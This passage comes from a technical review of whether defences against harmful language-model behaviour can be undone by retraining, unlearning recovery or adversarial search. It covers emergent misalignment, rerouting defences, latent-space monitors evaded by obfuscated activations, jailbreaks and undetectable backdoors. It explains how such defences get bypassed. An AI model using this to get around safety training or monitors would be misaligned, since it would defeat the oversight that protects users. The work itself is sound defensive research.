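Here z is a feature's activation in the model being trained, and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The penalty is averaged over the answer tokens, and λ sets its strength. It applies only when a feature moves from z₀ in the direction associated with misalignment. For example, if a feature that rose during the first fine-tuning has z₀ = 2, the penalty is 0.25 at z = 2.5 and zero at z = 1.

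With λ = 13,000, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six domains. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow tasks fell by about 4%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had found all 20 features using financial advice, so the success in other domains suggests that different fine-tunes produce misalignment in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives this idea some support, since three of its five highest-ranked attention-head locations recurred in every fine-tune it compared.

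Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that it depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. In those experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of response length. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the same training data with and without the penalty, so such an artifact is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, though it could affect their starting figure of 40%.

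### Misalignment returns with longer training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually came back, even with a strong penalty. The model they examined most closely had trained for two epochs with λ = 3,000 and gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time.

That model was trained with a much weaker penalty than the model that gave the 93% figure. In the one-epoch experiments on financial advice, a penalty of λ = 1,000 left 21% of answers misaligned. Some of the 32% may therefore be misalignment that the penalty never prevented. The steady rise over successive epochs, which also occurred at higher penalties, is better evidence that misalignment returned.

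The block loss stayed near zero throughout the longer training, so the model was not simply turning the 20 features back up. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three other explanations:

- **Feature drift:** the features changed meaning during training, so the penalty no longer acted on what had caused the misalignment.
- **Uncovered directions:** layers 1 to 20 learned to carry the misalignment in other features, or in directions that the autoencoder doesn't capture well.
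- **Downstream bypass:** layers 21 to 32, which the penalty's gradient doesn't reach, learned to produce misaligned answers despite the block.

One experiment tested for a downstream bypass by freezing layers 21 to 32 and training only the layers up to 20. Misalignment still returned, so its return didn't require changes in the later layers. Freezing them helped in the one-epoch experiments, where a strong penalty reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence. With all layers trainable, reducing misalignment to 2.8% made 12% of the answers incoherent. The later layers may therefore have helped the model get around the block, even though they weren't necessary.

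The freezing test also shows that only the part of the route before the frozen layers could have been new. The frozen layers kept their original weights, so they must already have been able to turn some layer-20 activations into misaligned answers. Training added the earlier computation that produced those activations.

The same test weakens the case for feature drift, because training could not change how the frozen layers responded to a feature. The early layers could still have started using a feature for something else. Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead rely on the fact that the autoencoder still reconstructed layer-20 activations accurately after the longer training. This is weaker evidence against drift, since a set of features can describe activations accurately even if some features have changed roles.

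### Locating the returned misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu next took the model that had become misaligned again and, for each token it generated, replaced its layer-20 activation with the one the original model computed for the same text. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, while 2% of answers were refusals and none were incoherent. The later layers kept their fine-tuned weights, so they could not produce the misalignment without a signal from layer 20 or earlier.

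They also patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time. Patching a layer before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or a later one. They consider this weak evidence that the early layers matter.

Patching showed roughly how deep in the network the misalignment arose, but not which features carried it, because each patch replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, including any unrelated to misalignment. To look for those features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their original search on the newly misaligned model and found another 20 features at layer 20. They scored each feature by how much misalignment it could induce in the original model plus how much it could remove from the misaligned one. The new features' scores averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set.

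Ustaomeroglu and Qu then expanded the penalty to 100 features, drawn from the original search and the new one. Misalignment was lower than with the original 20 at every stage of the longer training, but the expanded penalty only partly restored the effect. They take this as further evidence that the model had been using directions the original penalty did not cover.

The comparison can't separate the effect of the new features from the effect of using five times as many. In the one-epoch experiments, larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, and the source of the features made little difference among sets of the same size. A fairer comparison would use 100 features chosen without looking at the newly misaligned model and test them over the same number of epochs.

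Uncovered directions are still the best explanation of the three. The block probably missed some directions from the start, and the model learned during training to produce the behavior through them. The experiment doesn't show a dormant backup taking over, because the original model gave no misaligned answers on the test prompts and so had no such behavior for a backup to preserve.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to circuit breakers, whose loss covers the whole activation and not just 20 directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's fine-tuning rewarded bad advice throughout, which rerouting does not do, so training kept favoring changes that got around the block. BLOCK-EM is more relevant to what might happen if someone later fine-tuned a defended model on harmful text. In the closest test of rerouting, Le and colleagues blocked a harmless ability, and fine-tuning recovered little of it.

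Another approach is to delete directions during fine-tuning instead of penalizing their use. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, so the model has to learn its task without the removed concepts. Their results suggest that an internal constraint can change what a model learns from the same examples. But the model might use those concepts again after further training, and a direction that wasn't deleted could become a new route to the blocked behavior, as in BLOCK-EM.

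### Frozen safety weights

Researchers had suspected that fine-tuning could open alternative pathways well before BLOCK-EM. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried to stop fine-tuning from weakening refusal by freezing the parts of Llama2-7B-chat that mattered most for safety. They call these parts neurons, but they selected individual weights, scoring each by the size of

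weight × gradient of the loss on refusals

This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instruction-following examples and measured how often it answered harmful requests:

| Share of weights frozen | After 10 training examples | After 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 94% |
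| 67.27% | 23% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against very short fine-tuning. After 100 examples, it made almost no difference unless two thirds of the weights were frozen, and even then the difference was small. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning created pathways around the safety mechanism. They credit the idea to Lee and colleagues' study of toxicity, in which training left the toxic neurons in place and bypassed them. Wei and colleagues did not look for such pathways in their own model.

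The results can be explained without a new pathway. Freezing the safety weights was an incomplete block because it fixed how they respond to their input, but training the other weights could still change that input, as it did for the toxic neurons. If the changed input no longer triggers refusal, the model can answer harmful requests with abilities it already had. This explanation seems more likely when 10 harmless examples are enough to raise the rate to 53%, since so little training is unlikely to build a new way of answering such requests.

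### Concepts that return in other neurons

A new route is more plausible in the experiments in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024). Lo, Cohen and Barez trained three small language models to recognize names of people, places and organizations. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently each responded to place names than to other words, then removed the top half.

DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining on the same task and to 0.928 after eight.

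The concept also moved to an earlier layer. The neurons that responded most strongly to place names were most concentrated in layer 6, the last layer, before the removal and in layer 4 after retraining. One neuron had originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining it also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and "Bronze" later returned to its list of strongest words. Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons were primed to relearn the concept if they already represented something similar, but warn that the relationship is unclear.

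Retraining used labeled place names, so the model could learn the task again from the labels rather than recover the concept from what was left. Neurons that had represented similar things may have sped up this learning, but they weren't backups, because they couldn't do the task until their weights changed.

In DistilGPT2, removing the half of the neurons ranked most important lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking evidently didn't identify the neurons this model needed most. Much of the ability may therefore have survived the pruning, leaving the block incomplete before retraining began.

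### Testing for knowledge that unlearning left behind

Retraining can be more informative if it doesn't reteach the missing content. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested unlearning methods this way, including the representation-based method RMU. They split facts, such as the dates of unrelated events, into two groups so that knowing one group would not help anyone guess the other. After applying unlearning to both groups, they retrained the model on one and tested it on the other. Apart from lucky guesses, any correct answers had to come from information still in the weights.

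They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned during its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method tested, provided that the unlearning had not badly damaged other knowledge. Correct guesses slightly inflate this rate, but most of the information had still survived. Guessing among four possible answers gives 25%, so if the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or 80% of the original margin over guessing.

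Deeb and Roger checked their method with invented people and birthdays. They trained a model that had never seen these facts on one group of them, and it scored at most 31.2% on a second group, so learning the first group helped little with the second.

The result was different when researchers taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to make it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the unlearning methods but remained high for RMU. Testing on recently taught facts could therefore make some unlearning methods look more effective than they are on older knowledge.

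These experiments show that information survived, but not that retraining restored the original route to it. Retraining might remove whatever was blocking the old computation, or it might connect the surviving information to the output in a new way. The defense fails in both cases. A developer could try to remove the stored information if the old route returned, but would also have to prevent training from rebuilding access to whatever remained if the route was new.

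Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a control experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, called the oracle, on English only. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable on both English and Korean text. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle.

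When all three models were then trained on Korean, the one that had once known the language learned it much faster than the other two. Its advantage must have come from its weights, because its outputs had matched the oracle's. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, after a model was trained to behave as if it had never learned multiplication and division.

A model may relearn a blocked behavior faster than a fresh model learns it because training builds a new route from pieces the first model still has, so faster relearning doesn't show that the old route survived intact. Comparison with a fresh model would still make other experiments easier to interpret. If Lo and colleagues had also trained a model that had never learned the naming task, its learning speed could have shown how much of the pruned model's rapid recovery depended on what pruning had left behind.

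### Old knowledge behind new suppression

*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why unlearned facts return so easily. The researchers estimated each neuron's influence on a correct answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. A positive result means the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative result means it makes the answer less likely.

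Yang and colleagues found that unlearning mostly strengthened the negative influences on the answer, while the neurons that supported it kept much of their influence. Successful erasure should weaken those supporting neurons' influence. Further training could then bring back the answer by weakening the negative influences, without creating a new route.

The same paper proposes a remedy called SSIUU, which penalizes any growth in negative influence during unlearning, so the method has to reduce the positive influence instead. The table gives Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on forgotten facts that were not part of the retraining. Accuracy on these facts was 0% before retraining.

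| Unlearning method | After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts | After training on unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the facts to forget | 68.4% | 16.7% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% |

Random guessing would score about 33% on these questions. The figures in the last column are all below that, so they aren't evidence that unrelated instructions restored any knowledge. The 52.6% for RMU is harder to attribute to guessing and agrees with Deeb and Roger's result. SSIUU's 14.8% is encouraging, but it applies only to the kind of retraining that Yang and colleagues tried.

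*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers more direct evidence that blocked behavior can return by its old route, though in networks that learn logical clauses instead of language. After erasing one clause, the researchers fine-tuned the network on unrelated clauses and compared the resulting weight changes with those made by the erasure. Nearly all of the change from fine-tuning lay along the same line as the change from erasure, as one would expect if fine-tuning mainly reversed the erasure. It is unclear whether the same would hold in a language model.

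*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that language models can recover facts they forgot as a side effect of training. Training on new facts made recall of old ones collapse, but as training on the same new facts continued, recall of the old ones recovered before slowly declining again. The old facts never reappeared in training, so they must have survived in the weights. In a pretrained model, removing a single direction from each weight update also restored recall without the model having to relearn the facts. Both results suggest that training had temporarily blocked access to old knowledge.

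### When retraining recovers nothing

A failed recovery is harder to interpret than a successful one, because it may only mean that the training text was poorly chosen. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training on text in the same format as the test questions restored the missing answers, even though the text was about other people or things. Text about the forgotten people or things did not restore the answers when its format was different. A developer who retrained only on related topics could therefore wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

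Deeb and Roger used the same multiple-choice format for retraining and testing, which may have helped them recover so much. This doesn't change what their result means, because the format alone couldn't supply the answers.

*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports that a method based on projecting representations resisted relearning better than other methods. After five epochs of relearning, accuracy on the unlearned material was still below 40%, close to the 35% or so expected from guessing, while other methods had typically reached about 50%.

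That is a good result against this form of retraining, but it doesn't prove that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, such as a different layer. Retraining on some facts would then make only those facts accessible again, and the others could remain in the weights undetected.

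## Would an adversarial search reach such a route?

Retraining tests a defense by changing the model's weights. An adversarial search usually keeps the weights fixed and looks for an input that makes the defended model produce the blocked output. The two methods can reach different routes around the defense, so their successes aren't evidence of the same thing.

### Inputs and weights

With the weights fixed, a search can use only components already in the network and produce only combinations of activations that some input causes. Suppose both parts of the toy network max(p, b) depend on one property of the prompt, x, which ranges from 0 to 1, with p = 3x and b = 2x. At x = 1 they have their usual values of 3 and 2. No input makes p smaller than b, so b never supplies the output of the intact network. A defense that sets p to 0 at x = 1 puts the network in a state that no input could have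 produced, and b then supplies an output of 2.

Changing the weights removes this limit. Training could raise b above p or build a third component, as it seems to have done in BLOCK-EM. So if retraining brings harmful output back, the route may be new, whereas a route found by searching over inputs was already in the defended model, unless the input itself supplied the answer.

That exception matters because some searches aren't restricted to text. A model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, from a fixed list. A user of a chat service can only send text, but someone who holds the weights can feed in vectors that match no token. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that such vectors can reach very far. In most current transformers, each attention or MLP step computes

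new stream = x + f(norm(x))

where x is now the residual stream entering the step, norm is the normalization, and f is the attention or MLP layer. The normalization limits the size of what f receives, which also limits what f can write. In one dimension, suppose f always writes something between −1 and 1, and the target is 5. At x = 4 the result is at most 5, and at x = 6 it is at least 5. The result changes continuously with x, so somewhere in between it must equal 5. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to any number of dimensions. Working backward one step at a time then gives a set of embeddings for any state of any chosen layer.

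The proof requires f to be continuous and assumes nothing else about the weights, so it should cover rerouted models too. For any layer-20 activations the original model had while writing a harmful answer, some embeddings produce the same activations in the rerouted model. Rerouting can't eliminate those embeddings, though it can make them hard to find.

The theorem gives no method for finding the embeddings, and it lets a searcher choose the state of only one layer, because the activations at layer 10 determine those at layer 20. It also doesn't establish what a model knows. As Jiang and Haghtalab note, a function that returns its input unchanged can produce every output. They found embeddings that made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which the model can't have seen in training, so the sentence presumably came from the embeddings. A search over embeddings can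 therefore succeed without showing that the model had any route to the answer.

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary text either. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens, a finite number, whereas activations vary continuously. Almost all possible activations are therefore unreachable from text. Experiments are needed to determine whether text can get close enough to a harmful one.

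### How removing p exposes b

Many searches follow a gradient, which measures how much the output changes with a small change in each quantity that affects it. In the toy network, a small change in b has no effect on the output while p exceeds b, so the gradient with respect to b is zero.

| p, with b = 2 | Output | Gradient toward p | Gradient toward b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (intact) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
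| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (removed) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A searcher who works on the intact network gets no information about b. Once a defense sets p to 0, b receives the full gradient, and the searcher can follow it without knowing that b exists. Suppose b = 2x and the search starts at x = 0.5. The defended network's output is then 1, which is below 1.5, the level at which the toy network writes harmful text. The gradient points toward larger x, and the output becomes harmful past x = 0.75.

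The defender's training can use the same gradient in the opposite direction, so penalizing the output starts to lower b as soon as p drops below b. Both the attacker and the defender can therefore detect a backup in the defended model that was hidden in the intact one.

A developer should therefore run the search on the defended model itself. Inputs prepared on the original model will mostly exploit p, so if they fail, the developer learns little about b.

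The proof by Gong and colleagues that measurements of an intact model can miss a dormant backup contains a version of this argument. In their formula, q + (1 − q)b, the gradient with respect to b is 1 − q, which is 0 while the primary set works (q = 1) and 1 once it is gone (q = 0). If the primary set were half suppressed, the gradient would be 0.5, whereas in max(p, b) it stays at zero until p falls below b. How early a gradient-based search could detect a real backup would depend on which formula the backup resembles.

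Their experiments on GPT-2-small's backup heads suggest that gradients become more informative after a removal. A gradient-based score computed after removing the name movers had an AUC of 0.767, up from 0.665 for the best such score in the intact model. Comparing gradient-based scores from before and after the removal raised the AUC to 0.938. The post-removal score alone probably does worse because heads that already mattered in the intact model also score highly. That distinction doesn't matter for an adversarial search, which can use any head that helps produce the output.

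### Routes that the defender's gradient misses

This symmetry helps the defender when it holds, but it can fail for at least three kinds of route.

A gradient-based search can stall when a route needs several changes at once. Suppose that, with p gone, the output is b × c, and both b and c are 0 on the current input. The gradient with respect to each is the value of the other, so both gradients are zero. Neither the defender nor the searcher gets any signal, although raising both values to 1.5 would give an output of 2.25. Exact zeros are a special case. If both values start at 0.01 and each step moves them by a tenth of the gradient, the output passes 1.5 after 51 steps, so a nearly flat start may only delay the search.

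Thresholds can be harder to cross. If the output is max(0, b + c − 3) and both b and c are 1, small changes to either or both don't affect the output. Le and colleagues found something similar in their password-locked models before they added rerouting. In one small model, the value along the direction that controlled the lock was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As they moved the value from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, then rose steeply. But accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest logit, so the logits may have been shifting earlier, and a gradient on the logits might have been enough to detect the shift.

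Backups can also mask each other. If the output is max(p, b, c), with values 3, 2 and 2, removing p and then b still leaves 2 because c remains. Gong and colleagues prove their guarantee for interactions between the primary set and one candidate at a time, so it doesn't extend to two backups that mask each other. The developer would have to add b to the primary set and search again.

**Routes that only unfamiliar inputs use.** Suppose that, with p gone, the output is b = ws, where w = 2 is a weight and s is a feature of the text that is 0 throughout the defender's training set. The gradient with respect to w is s, which is 0 on every training example, so training never changes w. The gradient with respect to s is w, which is 2, so a searcher who can vary the input gets a strong signal. With real text, s changes in jumps as tokens change, so the gradient is only a rough guide, but the searcher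 still gets more signal than the defender did.

More varied training text would help, because a single example with s above 0 is enough to give w a gradient, but it is hard to know which features are missing.

The defender follows the gradient of a training loss, which may differ from the gradient of the harmful output. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and later layers add them to get the output. Training changes the activation from (2, 0) to (0, 2). These two activations are at right angles, so the rerouting loss and its gradient are both zero, but the output is still 2. An adversarial search that measures the output text still has a nonzero gradient along the second number.

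In practice, the upper layers of a rerouted model probably wouldn't support this route as readily. The defender could also add a penalty on the harmful text, which would block this route on the training text but leave it open in cases with no training example.

### Why a broken defense isn't evidence of a backup

Published tests have broken rerouted models. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the defense it tested may have failed to recognize the activations as harmful. If this is right, such failures do not prove that harmful output has a spare circuit.

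Suppose the toy defense sets p to 0 only when it classifies a prompt as harmful. If it misses a harmful prompt, p and the output both stay at 3, and b contributes nothing. If it detects the prompt, p drops to 0 and b produces an output of 2. Both outputs are above 1.5, so both count as successes in an attack's success rate, but only the output of 2 involves a backup. The missed prompt is a case of non-triggering, which removing b would not have prevented.

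Real rerouting has no separate detector, so the adapters redirect new activations only if they are similar enough to those from the training text.

The evidence for this reading is mixed. Some of the detectors that Bailey and colleagues trained on the rerouted model still flagged the successful cases. But the team also searched for activations that were nearly at right angles to a model's natural ones and preserved its behavior, and found none. If such activations are rare, harmful text seldom survives when rerouting does act, and most failures would have to be cases where rerouting wasn't triggered. Because the search was exploratory, its null result supports this conclusion only weakly.

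### An experiment that could separate them

To find out which explanation is right, a researcher would have to look inside the model during successful cases. The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the original and the rerouted model on the same prompt and harmful answer, and check whether the original harm representation is present in each.
2. If the rerouted model still has any of it, block it by setting it to the value it has on similar harmless text. If neither model has it, restore it to the value it has when the original model answers a plain harmful request.
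3. Let the rerouted model continue, and see whether it still writes the harmful answer.

The original model is needed to tell whether the representation is missing from the rerouted model because the adapters removed it or because the prompt never produced it.

| Where the harm representation is present | Change | If the harmful text stops | If the harmful text continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | Block it | The old computation was still producing the text, and the defense hadn't stopped it | Something else can produce the text, such as a parallel route or a dormant backup |
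| Original model only | Block whatever is left of it | The defense had acted, but incompletely | A second computation produces the text, or the old content survives in a new form |
| Neither model | Restore it | The defense works once the representation appears, so this was non-triggering | If the adapters redirected the restored activations, the text depends on something else; if they didn't, the result is inconclusive |

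If the text continues after a block, that would be the first real evidence of redundancy in a rerouted model, but it wouldn't show whether the redundancy comes from a dormant backup or a parallel route. To find out, the researcher would have to identify the components responsible and measure them in the original model.

A developer could also use the answer to decide what to repair. If the defense did not trigger, the developer would need training text that produces the activations it missed, whereas a second route would require a loss that acts on the components responsible for that route.

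The restoring step is the easiest to get wrong. The adapters in Zou and colleagues' models extend through layer 20, so the experiment needs to restore the representation in an early layer to test whether the adapters would redirect it. Restoring it above layer 20 tests only whether the unchanged layers can still use it. A restoration might also be too weak to have any effect. In the locked model with values of −28 and +68, setting the value to zero moves it only 29% of the way, well short of the threshold. A failed restoration doesn't show that the text is independent of the representation, because rerouting can disrupt the restored signal again in later layers, as it did when Le and colleagues tried to recover withheld answers.

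A successful restoration can also be misleading, because almost any large edit can disrupt a harmful answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied a small ordinary model whose refusals had been bypassed. Adding a harm direction to the activations restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the answer restored refusal every time, but so did replacing it with the average activation from harmless prompts. The proposed experiment would therefore need random edits of equal size as a control, and a check that the model still answers harmless requests normally.

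*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a similar pair of edits to study refusal. The first adds a missing signal back in roleplay prompts where the model has stopped refusing. If refusal then rises, the signal can contribute to refusal in that context. The second deletes the signal from plain harmful requests, and if refusal falls, refusal there depended on it.

### Has anyone run it?

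No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the full experiment on a rerouted model. The closest work, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), covers only the first step. It examined five successful jailbreaks of a rerouted Llama-3-8B and found that the model's activations on the harmful answers mostly looked harmless, but it did not restore or block anything.

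Here, an answer "looked harmless" if a classifier labeled it harmless based on the rerouted model's layer-20 activations. The researchers trained the classifier on that model's activations for the same two sets of text that had trained the defense, which redirects the activations for the harmful set. An answer classified as harmless therefore has activations like those the adapters leave alone, which suggests that rerouting didn't act. The original Llama model showed the same trend, so these cases probably belong in the table's last row, where neither model has the representation. Restoring the representation would be the obvious next step. Five cases are too few to show how often this happens.

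In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied harmful conversations with three chat models that had no rerouting. A direction in the activations generally separated harmful conversations from harmless ones better as the conversations went on. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the attacks did not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

The two studies may both be right, because they read activations at different positions and along different directions. Bullwinkel and colleagues read them on the model's answer, while Husieva and Alvarez read them at the end of the user's message. A model could represent a request as harmful and still process its own answer as ordinary text. The directions that best separated the conversations came from conversations of the same kind, whereas the adapters and Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifier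 were trained on single requests and answers. Directions from different kinds of harmful conversation were often only weakly similar, so a model may well represent harm in a form that the adapters never learned to redirect.

Husieva and Alvarez did not test whether the models used these directions, and they suggest that the separation may have improved only because later messages were more openly harmful. Still, their result shows how the experiment's first step could go wrong. A researcher who found a sign of harm anywhere in the model might conclude that the defense had been triggered and that a backup had taken over. The researcher has to check for the representation that the adapters learned to redirect, at the tokens where the adapters act on it.

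## How could anyone show that no route remains?

If someone ran that experiment and found that every failure was a case of non-triggering, the result would cover only those failures. A developer who wants to say that harmful output has no way left around a defense can, for now, support only narrower claims. From weakest to strongest, they are roughly these:

| Claim | What it takes | What it leaves open |
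|---|---|---|
| A given method found no backup | One search with that method | Backups the method misses |
| No set of up to k components acts as a backup | Ablating every such set | Larger sets, smaller parts, other prompts |
| The behavior didn't return within a given training budget | Retraining runs | Longer training, better-chosen text |
| The behavior stays below a bound on every input in a stated set | A mathematical proof | Inputs outside the set, changes to the weights |
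| The model never learned the capability | Control over everything it learned from | Whatever a prompt or later training supplies |

The order is only rough because the claims cover different things. A proof about inputs assumes fixed weights, so it may no longer apply after a little fine-tuning. Retraining tests what happens when the weights change, but only for the training runs that someone tried. In the earlier example where an output could grow through a weak second route, the output had reached 2% of its target after 20 steps and 95% after 3,000.

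### The cost of checking every combination

How strongly a failed search suggests that no backup exists depends on how good the search was. Punzo and colleagues' failure to find a compact replacement for the animacy circuit is evidence of this kind. Gong and colleagues' proof about perfectly dormant backups shows why searching only the intact model may provide very little evidence.

Ablating every combination would remove the dependence on a particular ranking method, but there are soon too many combinations to test. GPT-2-small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, which a computer can test. But the model's main name movers and their documented backups total eleven heads, and 144 heads form about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven. Testing all of these sets on a single prompt would take about 300 years at a million sets per second. The 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama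 model form 178 million triples, and the roughly 352,000 MLP neurons in Llama-7B form 62 billion pairs.

If ablating a large group of components doesn't change a behavior, a smaller set within the group could still matter. A developer could rule out all the smaller sets with this one test if ablating more components could only ever weaken a behavior, but networks don't have to work this way. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which three parts, A, B and C, feed an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If B and C always have the same value, they cancel, and the output equals A. When all three are 1, the output is 1. Removing B changes the output to 0, but removing C as well changes it back to 1.

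A defense that removes one component may appear to work until the loss of a second component undoes it. Something similar happens when a defense only weakens a harmful component and someone then deletes the component that was counteracting it. Finding no harmful route after removing one set of components therefore doesn't guarantee the same result for its subsets or supersets.

Conditional co-ablation avoids most of this computation. Gong and colleagues need two reference runs and two more for each candidate head, or 284 runs for the 141 heads other than the main name movers. The method needs so few runs because the developer has to know which heads to remove first, and because it tests the remaining heads one at a time.

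### Many circuits can be one mechanism

Another approach would be to list every circuit that can produce a behavior and check that the defense cuts all of them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, made such a list for a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons and only 18 connections. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 reproduced the function perfectly.

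They then asked which logic gates the neurons in each circuit could be computing. On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted a circuit equally well. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These 85 circuits must overlap heavily, since they have only 18 connections among them. Each has to reach the output through at least one of the last three connections, so cutting those three would disable every circuit. To block a behavior, a defense has to remove at least one essential part of each circuit that can produce it. If those circuits all pass through the same place, a defense can do this without anyone listing them. This favors defenses that act on a whole activation, as rerouting does, although a cut that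 disables every harmful circuit may also disable many harmless ones.

Searches in larger models can also make one mechanism look like many. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing D after "A B C D … A B C". They extracted 75 circuits, using common tokens for some and rarer ones for others. The circuits differed, even between repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency. Yet connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance in the four larger models.

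Makou and colleagues suggest that the differences come from the search, which removes connections one at a time. If either of two connections is enough, the search drops one, and small differences in the data can determine which. Someone who finds two different circuits for harmful output may therefore have found the same mechanism twice. The study compared connections between components, so it could have missed differences at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

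Removing a circuit and checking whether the behavior survives is more informative. Makou and colleagues ablated one circuit in each model while choosing how small their circuits should be, and copying accuracy fell to 0% every time. The Pythia-1.4B circuit contained about 2,100 of 80,581 connections (2.6%). So at least one behavior in a real language model has no working alternative outside a fairly small circuit, on those prompts and with that kind of ablation. However, copying is much simpler than writing a harmful answer.

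### What a clean test record means

Developers can also test the output without looking for circuits. If a defended model produces harmful output on a random prompt with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If n tests produce no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, that limit is 0.1%. At that rate, a service that answers ten million prompts like those tested each day could still give up to 10,000 harmful answers daily.

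The calculation applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Attackers choose their prompts, and a failure that is rare among random prompts may be easy to produce on purpose. Suppose a backup takes over only when a prompt starts with one particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ such sequences, so random testing would practically never find the right one, but someone who knew it could trigger the backup every time.

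*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that random testing also can't distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because with a feasible number of samples, either would almost certainly produce no failures. It therefore poses the problem of estimating such small probabilities efficiently. Specifically, the problem is to estimate how often a model that always writes its top-ranked token would write one particular token, over prompts drawn from a known distribution.

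One way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to split it into stages that are individually common. If a tenth of prompts bring the token's score up to a first level, a tenth of those reach a second level, and so on, then nine stages give a probability of 10⁻⁹ without the need to draw a billion prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses such stages and targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It also proposes a way to score the estimates, since an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can cause a false alarm.

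This method should take much less work than a proof, but it gives an estimate, not a guarantee. It presumably works best when the score rises gradually before a failure. A backup pathway that has no effect until some threshold and then takes over completely would provide no intermediate stages. Harmful answers are also long, and no single token defines them.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Some hidden behavior may be impossible to detect with any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) considers a malicious trainer who plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets someone with a secret key change what the model does on prepared inputs. It proves two results under standard cryptographic assumptions.

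If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient test based on running the model will detect it. A second result covers only certain methods that learn on top of random features, but there the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer only needs to tamper with the random numbers and can otherwise follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data.

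The theorem gives no reason to expect undetectable backups in an honestly trained model, because ordinary training involves no malicious designer and no secret key. If a dormant backup exists, it is probably a by-product of training that nobody deliberately made hard to find.

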